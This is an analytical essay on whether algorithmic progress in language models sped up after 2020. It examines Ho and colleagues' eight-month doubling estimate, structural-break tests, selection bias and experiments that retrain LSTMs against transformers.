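# Did algorithmic progress in language models change pace after 2020? Testing for a structural break

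## What algorithmic progress means and what would count as a structural break

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The work of training one is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the number of operations needed to reach a given performance. Faster chips don't count as algorithmic progress, because they do the same operations in less time. The name is a little misleading, because better training data also lowers the number of operations needed. For that reason, a post in *Gradient Updates*, an opinion newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, uses the term "software progress" instead.

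The usual starting point for the rate is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The estimate is based on how well published models predicted standard test texts. Most of those models were recurrent networks, early transformers or relatives of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Developers have since changed how they build and train models, so the same rate may not apply to newer ones.

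### Compute as a unit of progress

Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The standard approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

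In the older literature, performance means loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3.0 gives a perplexity of about 20, which is the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens; a loss of 2.3 gives about 10. Loss falls in a fairly predictable way as models and datasets grow, following L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the lowest loss any model can reach on that text, and the other letters are constants. This regularity lets researchers express an improvement as an amount of compute.

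Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, express the benefit of a new method as an equivalent increase in training compute. If a model trained with the method at compute C outperforms one trained without it at the same compute, C′ is the estimated compute the old approach would have needed to do equally well. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so if the old approach would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a method as useful overall as five times the compute, since many methods help in a single domain, while extra training compute tends to help everywhere.

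A single number also omits any dependence on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace it with a function f(C), defined so that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. If f is constant, the new algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If f grows with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and a laboratory that trains larger models gets a larger reduction from the same algorithm.

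Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. A training run of 10^24 FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as a reference has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP. Progress in efficiency is often given as a doubling time. If efficiency doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, so an 8-month doubling time means 2^1.5, or 2.83x a year. Growth of 3x a year means a doubling time of 7.6 months, and 20x a year means 2.8 months. Ho and colleagues model efficiency gains in parameters and data separately, then add the two growth rates. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

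All of this describes catch-up progress when some model has already reached the performance in question. The compute needed to match last year's best model can fall faster or slower than the best model improves.

### The methods at issue

A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates that control how much of that memory to keep, overwrite or pass on. LSTMs date from 1997 and were a leading design for language models from about 2012 until the transformer replaced them. Their training is hard to spread over many processors because each step needs the result of the one before it.

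The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, uses a mechanism called attention that lets every token draw directly on the tokens around it, without a running memory. In training, the network processes all positions in a passage at once. Leading language models began using it in 2018, with OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT.

An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses all its parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network consist of many parallel sub-networks (the experts), and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters for the same number of operations per token. Google trained very large mixture-of-experts models in 2021. It is harder to tell when developers began using the design in leading commercial models, because they often keep their designs secret. OpenAI never confirmed widespread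 reports that GPT-4 (2023) was a mixture-of-experts model, while Google said in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro was.

These are all choices about pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training is the later training that shapes the model for use, and it includes instruction tuning. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of people following instructions and, in the version OpenAI released as InstructGPT in 2022, then train it further against a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. The compute-equivalent gain from instruction tuning varies widely with the test. Davidson and colleagues put it above 3,900 for following instructions and found no gain on many other language benchmarks.

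Distillation trains a smaller student model on the outputs of a larger teacher. The idea is old, but it had reached a major commercial model line by May 2024, when Google said it had distilled Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Distillation is hard to fit into the definitions above. Counts of training compute usually include the student but not the teacher, so the saving looks larger than it is. Distillation is also almost purely catch-up progress. As the Epoch AI newsletter post notes, if nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities but does not let a 10^25 FLOP run reach higher ones.

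Reinforcement learning for reasoning lets a model write out long chains of intermediate steps and rewards it when the final answer is correct. Epoch AI dates the first reasoning models to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Reasoning models use more compute each time they answer, which training compute doesn't include.

### Three forms of break

In econometrics, a structural break is a change in a regression's coefficients at some date. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, write the general case as a sequence of regimes, each with its own coefficients. They call the structural change pure if every coefficient may change and partial if some stay fixed. The simplest regression for algorithmic progress is a straight line, log E = a + b·t, where E is the efficiency of the year's leading models relative to some fixed older algorithm and t is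 time.

A level shift changes a but not b, so efficiency jumps once and then grows at the old rate. A slope change alters b, so efficiency grows at a different rate from then on. In *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Perron (1989) modelled the 1929 crash as a sudden drop in the level of American economic series, and the 1973 oil shock as a lasting change in the slope of postwar output. The two changes can also happen together, and the documentation for Estima's statistics package RATS treats this combination as a separate type, the "full break".

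In the third form, the trend line stays straight but the cause of the growth changes. Detecting this requires adding a compute term to the regression: log E = a + b·t + g·log C, where C is the compute of the leading training runs. Suppose that at first all the growth comes from the time term, b·t, because researchers find new methods that triple efficiency each year at any scale. Then the discoveries stop, but runs grow 4x a year, and the efficiency gain from an existing scale-dependent method grows roughly as the 0.8 power of compute. Since 4^0.8 is about 3, efficiency continues to triple each year.

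The invented figures below start from 1 and triple each year unless something breaks after year 1.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Level shift (one extra factor of 10) | 1 | 3 | 90 | 270 | 810 |
| Slope change (from 3x to 10x a year) | 1 | 3 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Change of driver (from new methods to larger runs) | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |

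No test on the efficiency series alone could distinguish the last row from the first. The two would differ only if compute stopped growing, in which case efficiency would keep tripling if there had been no break but stop improving if the driver had changed.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that growing compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress up to 2023. The training budgets of notable models grew by a steady 4.1x a year, so date and compute rose together, and it would be hard to separate b from g with a regression on leading models alone. The measured rate of progress also depends on the reference algorithm. In one of their illustrations, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with a dense transformer, because its advantage over the dense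 transformer stays at 2x. Changing the reference algorithm partway through a series can therefore create an artificial change in slope. There could also be a real shift in what drives progress, from scale towards something else. The Epoch AI newsletter post observes that capabilities have lately improved without much growth in training compute, and its writer thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

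A level shift can also continue the old trend. If that trend was itself a series of jumps, with the move from LSTMs to transformers as a very large one, then another large jump in 2024 would fit the same pattern. It would count as a break only if jumps had become larger or more frequent, and there have been few large ones to compare.

### Three series that could break

"Progress" in this debate can mean pre-training efficiency, total algorithmic progress or measured capability, and a break in one does not imply a break in the others.

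Ho and colleagues measured pre-training efficiency, meaning the compute needed to reach a given loss. They deliberately left out prompting tricks, fine-tuning and other later enhancements. Total algorithmic progress adds the gains from post-training. It is closer to what most people want to know but much harder to estimate, since developers publish little about how much compute post-training takes. Measured capability is how well models do on tests, whatever the cause. One measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks, using models tested on more than one of them to estimate their relative difficulty. A single ECI value means nothing by itself, but Epoch AI intends a gap of ten points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Another measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task,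 measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

If pre-training efficiency slows from 3x to 1.5x a year just as post-training begins to contribute 2x a year, pre-training has a clear break but total algorithmic progress stays at 3x. A capability score can also speed up without any change in algorithmic progress. If algorithms keep improving at 3x a year while training compute growth rises from 4x to 12x a year, effective compute growth rises from 12x to 36x a year, and a score that rises with the logarithm of effective compute climbs about 44% faster. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012), a set of lectures on forecasting, makes the same distinction for regressions generally, between a change in the relation between the variables and a change in the inputs alone. A standard test can indicate the first when only the inputs have changed.

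The distinction matters because the most visible evidence of a change concerns capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models. This is a reason to suspect a break in total algorithmic progress, but it provides very little evidence about pre-training.

### What a forecaster stands to get wrong

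Published estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ widely. The Epoch AI newsletter post lists 3x a year from Ho and colleagues and 20x a year as Aaron Scher's overall guess in 2025, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. Over three years, 3x compounds to 27x and 20x to 8,000x. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would, after three years, take about 4 × 10^24 at the lower rate and about 10^22 at the higher one, which many more organisations could afford. The estimates cover different models and measures, though, so the gap between them is not evidence that the rate rose.

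For forecasting, the form of a break matters as much as whether one occurred. After a level shift, the old growth rate still holds, but from a new starting point. After a slope change, the old rate is wrong, and the error compounds every year. After a change of driver, the old rate works until the new driver slows, which could happen if, for example, chips or power ran short.

Hansen says there is no good theory of how to forecast after a break. His practical advice is to split the data at the estimated break date and fit the trend to the later data. He also cites work showing that the best window includes some earlier observations, which add some bias but reduce the noise of a short sample. For reasoning models, the later period begins only in September 2024, so a forecaster who discards all earlier data has about two years left.

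## The historical rate estimated from published perplexity results, 2012–2023

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and see how much compute later models need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image classifiers in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 classifier, eventually fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Later estimates for language models built on this approach.

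The estimated pace of algorithmic progress depends on the performance target. Early models could have reached an easy target with a bit more compute, so algorithms seem to matter little. An early design might have needed an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard one, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the choice of target can change the estimated pace by around a factor of ten.

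Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), avoided this problem by fitting a curve to many models at once, which in effect averages over all the possible targets. Ho and colleagues then applied the same idea to language models. Ho describes two drawbacks of the method in an essay, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). It needs a lot of data, which is rarely available, and it assumes a particular form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

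### The 231 models

Ho and colleagues gathered about 410 models from 226 papers. They could use the 231 with a known publication date, parameter count, training-set size and perplexity on one of three standard texts. Two of the texts, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, come from Wikipedia and share a test set, though WikiText-103 has far more training text. The third, Penn Treebank, is an older, smaller collection of newspaper articles. For the main analysis they kept at most three models per paper, so that papers reporting many similar models would not dominate.

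The sample differs substantially from today's models. After cleaning, it contains 103 transformers and 127 other models, most of them recurrent networks. Around 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, while the frontier at the time of the paper was about 10^25 FLOP. About 85% had also trained on the benchmark's own training text, which was normal when researchers built a model for a single test. Training on that text doesn't seem to drive the result, since fitting only those models gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, well within the main estimate's range.

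Besides post-training, Ho and colleagues left out models that used distillation, pruning or retrieval of outside text, because they expected such models to scale differently. The estimate therefore omits two of the developments that make people suspect a break. Mixture-of-experts models are not on the exclusion list, but the equation comes from work on dense transformers.

### From the equation to a doubling time

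The regression starts from the scaling law in the previous section and lets both of its error terms shrink with the publication date:

L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

As before, L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the lowest reachable loss. Y is the publication date in years, and Y₀ is a reference year. A sets the size of the error from having too few parameters, and B sets the size of the error from having too little data. The exponents α and β determine how fast those errors fall as N and D grow. The new coefficients, p and q, are the yearly rates at which the errors shrink when N and D stay the same.

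We can convert q into a rate of progress by finding how much extra data would have the same effect as a year of better algorithms. One year of progress multiplies the data term by e^(−q). Multiplying D by e^(q/β) has the same effect, because raising that factor to the power β gives e^q. Effective data therefore grows by a factor of e^(q/β) each year and doubles every T_D = (β/q) · ln 2 years. Similarly, effective parameters double every T_N = (α/p) · ln 2 years. Adding the two growth rates gives the doubling time for effective compute, T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D).

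The central estimates in the final version of the paper are α = 0.083, p = −0.001, β = 0.030 and q = 0.038. At these values, a year of progress is worth about 3.5 times as much data and essentially no extra parameters, and T_C is 6.6 months. The paper reports 6.1 months for this model, which is the median over many resampled datasets. The regression therefore attributes almost all of the progress to data efficiency, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish better use of data from better data.

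The estimated rate depends heavily on β, a very small number in the denominator with a 90% interval of 0.020 to 0.050. With q held at 0.038, raising β from the bottom of that interval to the top lengthens the doubling time for effective data from 4.4 months to 10.9.

### The eight-month result and its two intervals

Ho and colleagues compared 15 versions of the equation, each at six strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients). They used leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting the equation to all models except one, predicting the result for the omitted model, and repeating this for each model. They preferred version 7, which has a separate A and B for each benchmark and sets E to zero because they could not estimate E reliably from the data. It explains about 91% of the variation in the held-out results.

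The headline estimate of one halving about every eight months is the same in the March 2024 preprint and the final NeurIPS paper, but the interval in the abstract widened from 5–14 months to 2–22 months.

| | March 2024 preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model: median doubling time | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |
| Preferred model: 95% interval | 4.5–14.3 | 2.4–14.8 |
| Pooled across models: median | 7.8 months | 7.5 months |
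| Pooled across models: 95% interval | 1.5–17.6 | 0.9–24.6 |
| Interval in the abstract | 5–14 (95%, preferred model) | 2–22 (90%, pooled) |
| Compute-equivalent gain from the transformer | 7.2x | 9.6x |
| Compute-equivalent gain from the Chinchilla rule | 1.75x–4x | 1.25x–1.6x |

Ho and colleagues give two reasons for the change: they rechecked the data and fixed errors, and they changed how they pool the estimates. The preprint pooled the ten best combinations of equation and penalty, so the same equation could count several times. The final version pools the best fit of each equation, which captures more of the disagreement between equations. But the table suggests that much of the apparent widening comes from the two abstracts quoting different intervals. The preprint's abstract gives the interval for the preferred model, while the final version's gives the interval for the pooled estimate,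 which was always wider.

Either way, the uncertainty is enormous, ranging from about 1.5x a year (a doubling time of 22 months) to 64x a year (a doubling time of 2 months). Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of the very fast end of this range.

Most of the robustness checks in the final version give somewhat shorter doubling times than eight months. Allowing for vocabulary size gives 5.5 months, estimating E gives 5.4, and modelling the correlation between results from the same paper gives 4.5. The definition of D matters more, since counting every token the model processed, including repeats, gives 3.0 months. If one also assumes a single pass through the data wherever the number of passes is unknown, the interval includes zero progress.

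An appendix uses the older method of fixed targets. In the final version, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 model from Nvidia, halved every 11.7 months, and for ALiBi, a later transformer variant, every 16.6 months. These comparisons use models from 2019 onwards, so they are the closest the paper comes to a recent rate, and both are slower than a halving every eight months. I wouldn't rely on them, though, because each uses a handful of models, and the same exercise in the preprint gave 5.9 months for GPT-2's level and 6.9 for that of Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind.

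### The transformer, Chinchilla and the 22,000x

To estimate how much of the progress came from the transformer, Ho and colleagues added a constant that multiplies the loss of every transformer in the sample. The fitted constant lowers a transformer's loss by 5.4%. Because loss falls slowly with compute, an older architecture would need 9.6 times the compute to match that reduction (90% interval 4.3x to 34.5x). They estimate that this is about 23% of all the algorithmic gains, or nearly two years' worth. Three of the other equations imply notably larger gains.

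This set-up could hardly have detected a transformer advantage that grows strongly with scale, because a fixed percentage cut in loss is equivalent to nearly the same factor in compute at any size. The estimates are close, at 8.4x for a training run of 10^22 FLOP and 9.6x for one of 10^25 FLOP.

The Chinchilla rule concerns how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in roughly equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Ho and colleagues calculated how much compute the newer rule saves from the two published scaling laws, not from their 231 models. The saving is 1.25x at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6x at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion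 parameters. The preprint gave 1.75x and 4x. In both versions, the gain rises with scale but is very small compared with the total.

The often-quoted total of 22,000x extrapolates the fitted rate over 2014 to 2023, the nine years for which the sample has models with known compute. People sometimes wrongly apply it to the whole of 2012 to 2023. At one halving every eight months, or 2.83x a year, reaching 22,000x takes about 9.6 years, and eleven years would give about 93,000x. The pooled median halving time of 7.5 months gives roughly 22,000x in nine years.

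The figure is much less precise than it looks. Over the same nine years, the preferred model's median of 6.1 months compounds to about 210,000x, while the slow end of the pooled 90% interval gives only 28x. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their data directly shows a gain of 22,000x, or even 10,000x. They also warn that some innovations may help only at large scale and others only at small scale, a possibility that Gundlach and colleagues later tested by retraining old and new architectures.

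### One rate for all years

The equation assumes a constant rate, so these results cannot show that the rate was constant. It uses one p and one q for the whole period, so the fit returns a single average rate even if the true rate changed. Some of the 15 versions allow the rate to differ between benchmarks, but none allows p or q to differ between years.

Three versions let the scaling exponents vary. Number 13 gives transformers their own α and β. Number 14 drops p and q and lets the exponents drift with the date instead, and number 15 includes both kinds of change. Ho and colleagues write that their preferred version outperforms all three, which was narrowly true in the preprint. But in the final table of prediction errors, where lower is better, the best fit of the preferred version scores 0.0468, compared with 0.0438 for number 13 and 0.0461 for number 15.

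I think number 13 is the interesting one because, if transformers have different exponents from recurrent networks, their advantage changes with the size of the training run, as in the change of driver described in the previous section. The difference in error is too small to establish that the exponents differ, but a constant, scale-independent rate isn't the only explanation that fits these data.

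Model 14 fits badly, with an error of 0.0514 at best and above 0.06 whenever a penalty is applied. Ho and colleagues take this as evidence that changes in the exponents were negligible. That conclusion may be premature, because their formula makes the exponents vary with the logarithm of the year. If this means the calendar year, the logarithm rises by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so the exponents could hardly change unless their coefficients were very large, and the penalty discourages large coefficients.

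Ho and colleagues ran one direct test for a change of rate. They added a variable that is 0 for models published before the start of a given year and 1 for later ones, then compared the doubling times on either side. They tried each cutoff from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff in every case, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and that the test is too weak to rule out smaller ones.

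Even the 2017 result is hard to interpret. The transformer appeared that year, and the sample has few earlier models. Around the same time, developers were moving from whole words to word pieces, which can cut perplexity by about 30% in an otherwise unchanged network. A normal year of algorithmic progress in this sample cuts it by about 10%, so the switch alone could look like more than three years of progress. A test that lets only the rate change could easily register such a one-time jump as a lasting acceleration.

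Ho and colleagues also use the test to argue against a slowdown. In their breakdown, data efficiency accounts for 32% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2018 transformer, but only 13% of the improvement from that transformer to Gopher in 2021. They favor faster compute growth over slower algorithmic progress after the transformer as the explanation, because the doubling time doesn't lengthen after a 2018 cutoff. Their reading is reasonable, but it relies on the same weak test.

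When Ho and colleagues fitted the 127 non-transformers alone, the 90% interval for the doubling time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months, where a negative number means that algorithms got worse. They don't report how many of the models date from before and after 2020, but splitting the data there would also produce imprecise estimates.

The preferred model's 90% interval runs from 1.1 to 3.6 doublings a year, which implies a standard error of about 0.8. Splitting the sample into two equal halves and fitting each separately would give a standard error of about 1.6 doublings a year for the difference between their rates. The rate would then have to rise from 2 doublings a year to 5, or from 4x to 32x a year, for the change to be statistically significant. A good chance of detecting a rise from 3x to 9x a year would require around eight times as many models. These rough figures are optimistic, because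 each half would also cover fewer years, which makes its trend harder to estimate.

More models of the same kind might not be enough because compute and date rise together, as Ho and colleagues point out in their limitations. Models of unusual size for their year, such as small runs with the newest methods, would help most. Later models would also need published parameter counts, dataset sizes and perplexities on the same texts as earlier models. Leading developers now publish little of this, which is one reason later estimates use benchmark scores instead.

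### Selection bias

Compute and date rise together, which makes the estimate imprecise but doesn't by itself bias it. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that there is also a bias. The equation assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good algorithms, when in fact their quality differs. Laboratories also choose how much compute and data to use after learning how good their algorithms are, for instance from small experiments. Unmeasured differences in algorithm quality may therefore be correlated with compute and data.

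Whitfill works this through for data alone, leaving out the parameter term and E. Taking logarithms, the true relation is

ln L = ln B − β ln D − q(Y − Y₀) − βε

where ε is how much better or worse a laboratory's algorithms are than the average for that year. The regression leaves out ε. Suppose laboratories with better algorithms use less data, because they can already win without it. Models with small datasets then do better than their data would explain, so data looks less useful than it is and the estimate of β comes out too low. But datasets grew over the years, and some of the improvement that came from this growth now has nowhere to go except the year term, so q comes out too high. The rate of progress is q/β, and both errors push it up. In this case the regression really does count some of the effect of scale as algorithmic progress.

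The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If the companies with the most data also have the best algorithms, which is at least as plausible, β is overestimated and the regression understates progress. Whitfill does not claim to know which is true.

Whitfill estimates the size of this bias by comparing exponents. β is around 0.37 in controlled experiments, which hold the algorithm fixed and so avoid the bias, but about 0.04 in the preprint by Ho and colleagues. If the whole gap is bias, the rate of progress is overstated by a factor of about nine. A doubling time of eight months would then become six years, or growth of about 12% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two numbers could differ for many other reasons.

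One such reason that seems important to me is that the experiments measure how fast the loss approaches a floor, E, while the preferred regression has no floor. Loss flattens as it nears a floor, so an equation without one will tend to find a smaller exponent even if there is no selection. Ho and colleagues considered this and gave it little weight, because adding E barely changed their exponents. But their fit put E at about zero for WikiText-103, which would mean that a large enough model could predict Wikipedia perfectly. Ho and colleagues think the gap more likely comes from the limited range of compute in the sample, over which scaling laws with quite different exponents look much alike.

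Whitfill also ran a simulation with the real dataset sizes and dates and found a bias far smaller than ninefold. With true progress set at 45% a year, the regression estimates 93% if the correlation between data and hidden quality is −0.5, and 16.5% if it is +0.5. These figures depend on a guess about how much laboratories differ in quality, and Whitfill advises against taking the exact sizes seriously. I would treat the factor of nine as a sign of how fragile the estimate is, not as a correction to apply.

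Ho and his co-authors do not appear to have published a direct reply. The closest to one is *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's later post in Epoch AI's newsletter. It calls the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain" because of limited observational data and dubious statistical assumptions, but still concludes that nearly all the evidence points to very fast progress.

Selection bias matters for detecting a break around 2020 mainly if the selection changed. A constant bias would distort the rate in the same direction before and after 2020, and might leave the comparison roughly intact. But small academic models make up much of the earlier literature, and if the best algorithms and the largest datasets have since become concentrated in the same few companies, the correlation between the two may have moved from negative towards positive. That shift would lower the measured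 rate even if the true rate had not changed, and could hide a real acceleration. Whitfill suggests looking for something that changed laboratories' compute without affecting their algorithms, or running experiments in which the researcher assigns compute to each algorithm.

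## Experiments that retrain old and new architectures

Retraining old designs avoids the main weaknesses of a regression on published results. The researcher sets the compute for each model, trains every model on the same text and knows exactly which parts differ. Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT's FutureTech laboratory, used this method to try to account for the 22,000x gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Their paper came out in November 2025 and appeared at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2026. They have since revised several of its main figures. At the small scales where they could afford to train, they found gains of less than 10x, or less than 100x after adding published estimates for methods they hadn't tested. They attribute most of the rest to the move from LSTMs to transformers, which seems to bring larger gains in larger training runs.

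### Removing one component at a time

In the first set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They put one older component back, retuned the learning rate (the size of each training step), and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that loss because even the worst variant could reach it. It corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, so these are very weak models.

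| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising activations before each block | Normalising them after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW, which adapts the step for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09x |
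| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05x |

Researchers usually estimate the combined effect of such gains by multiplying them. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by building a "Retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, that combines the older normalisation, position encoding, activation function and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern transformer should be 3.55x as efficient as the Retro one, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 1.33x. For the whole step from an LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplication predicts a gain of 21.7x, compared with a measured gain of 7.9x.

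Their explanation is that the parts of a design suit one another, so an old part works less well in a new model than in its original one. The size of the effect is uncertain. The 1.33x comes from lines fitted through many runs, while comparing individual training curves gives 2.7x, and 5.9x for the whole step from the LSTM. Either way, the combined gain is smaller than the product, which is a reason to distrust any total calculated by multiplying the headline gains of separate papers.

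### A gain that grows with compute

For the second set, they trained LSTMs, Retro transformers and modern transformers at eight widths, with the transformers ranging from 1.6 to 29 million parameters. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute, from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate as compute grows, so the gain from one to the other is roughly constant. The LSTM improves more slowly. It needs 7.9 times the modern transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 4.4.

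A small difference in slope has a large effect on the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose the transformer's loss above the floor falls as C^(−a) and the LSTM's as C^(−b), with a larger than b. The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C then grows as C^(a/b), and the compute-equivalent gain grows as C^(a/b − 1). The gain would be constant if a equaled b, but if a is a third larger, the gain grows tenfold with every thousandfold increase in compute.

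To turn this into progress over time, Gundlach and colleagues used the typical training compute of notable models in each year. At 2017 compute, the extrapolated gain from LSTM to transformer is about 77x, well above the 9.6x that Ho and colleagues got from a regression that all but required the gain to be constant. For 2023, they put compute at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the transformer accounts for 352x and the Chinchilla rule for another 3.7x. All other changes contribute about 2.6x, for a total of 3,360x. In logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total.

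The first version of the paper gave 6,930x for the same period. The abstract by Gundlach and colleagues on the ICML site still gives that figure, with "close to 90%" of it scale-dependent. The 91% figure that also circulates comes from an extension in the first version that ran to 2025 and reached 21,400x. The revision halved the total mainly by cutting the transformer's share from 725x to 352x. The argument still holds, but such a large change between versions suggests that the estimate is not very precise.

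The experiments' new total is smaller than 22,000x by a factor of 6.5. In the first version, Gundlach and colleagues suggested that better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and a long tail of small methods could fill a gap of this kind. But the 22,000x covers only nine years, and they compare it with a period of eleven. Over eleven years, the fitted rate would leave a gap of nearly thirtyfold. The regression is also so imprecise that a total in the thousands is well inside its interval. The experiments are therefore compatible with the old estimate but don't do much to confirm it.

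### From 10^17 FLOP to 10^22

The largest of these training runs used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The 2023 figure is therefore extrapolated from a fitted line across a further factor of 65,000 in compute, so a small error in the line's slope produces a large error in the figure.

If the transformer exponent a is 0.094, as in the first version, and the LSTM exponent b is 0.070, the gain grows another 44-fold over that range. It grows 16-fold if b is 0.075 and 138-fold if b is 0.065, and nobody knows the LSTM exponent that precisely. Published exponents for transformers alone run from about 0.09 to 0.15, depending on the text and the tokenizer. In their own sensitivity tests, Gundlach and colleagues find that the extrapolated gain ranges from 485x to 35,860x, or from 17x to 2.16 million x under wider assumptions.

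The LSTM is the weak point in this comparison because researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers but have put almost no effort into scaling LSTMs. For example, an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters reached a loss of 6.5 with the dropout settings that earlier LSTM work recommended (dropout switches off random parts of a network during training), but 5.9 without dropout. At the transformer's exponent, an improvement of that size would take more than four times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues found and fixed that problem, but they accept that better settings at larger sizes could shrink the gap or change its slope. They note that researchers long believed plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for transformers, until others found settings that closed most of the difference.

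All the LSTMs in the scaling runs have a single layer. One layer beat two at both the smallest and the largest sizes tested, but more layers might work better in a network thousands of times larger. If so, the fitted line understates how well a well-designed large LSTM could perform.

The vocabulary of 50,257 tokens causes another problem. In an LSTM of width 64, about 3.2 million of the 3.3 million parameters are in the table that stores a vector for each token, and a transformer of the same width needs the same table. The smallest models in the comparison therefore have most of their parameters in a part they share. This could hide some of the transformer's advantage at that size and make the gain look more dependent on scale than it is. According to later work that Gundlach and colleagues cite, a similar problem affected Kaplan and colleagues, who got their scaling exponents wrong partly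 because they used small models and left these tables out of the parameter count.

Some biases work against scale dependence. The models process passages of only 128 tokens, which rarely expose the LSTM's main weakness, using information from much earlier in a text. Also, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is the trend value for notable models in 2023, while the largest runs by then used around 10^25. If the gain rises as compute to the power 0.35, it would be about ten times as large for those runs.

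Byrnes (2026) reports in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that Ho's later post for Epoch AI's newsletter mostly endorses the paper, including its point about how scale-dependent methods affect Ho's own regression, but also notes that the experiments were small.

### A second set of experiments

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had already sorted methods by how they respond to scale. Compute-independent advances help about equally at any size, while compute-dependent ones do little or even harm in small models but help in large ones. The paper classed the transformer as compute-dependent, with a gain of 20x to 50x.

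That estimate comes from the training compute reported in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The basic version took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and translated at least as well as a rival that took 7.7 × 10^19, about 23 times as much. A larger version took 2.3 × 10^19 and roughly matched a system that took 1.2 × 10^21, about 52 times as much. The range is not far below the 77x that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2017. But it is based on translation quality instead of loss on general text, and the 1.2 × 10^21 system was an ensemble (several separately trained models working together), which uses a lot of extra compute for a small gain in accuracy.

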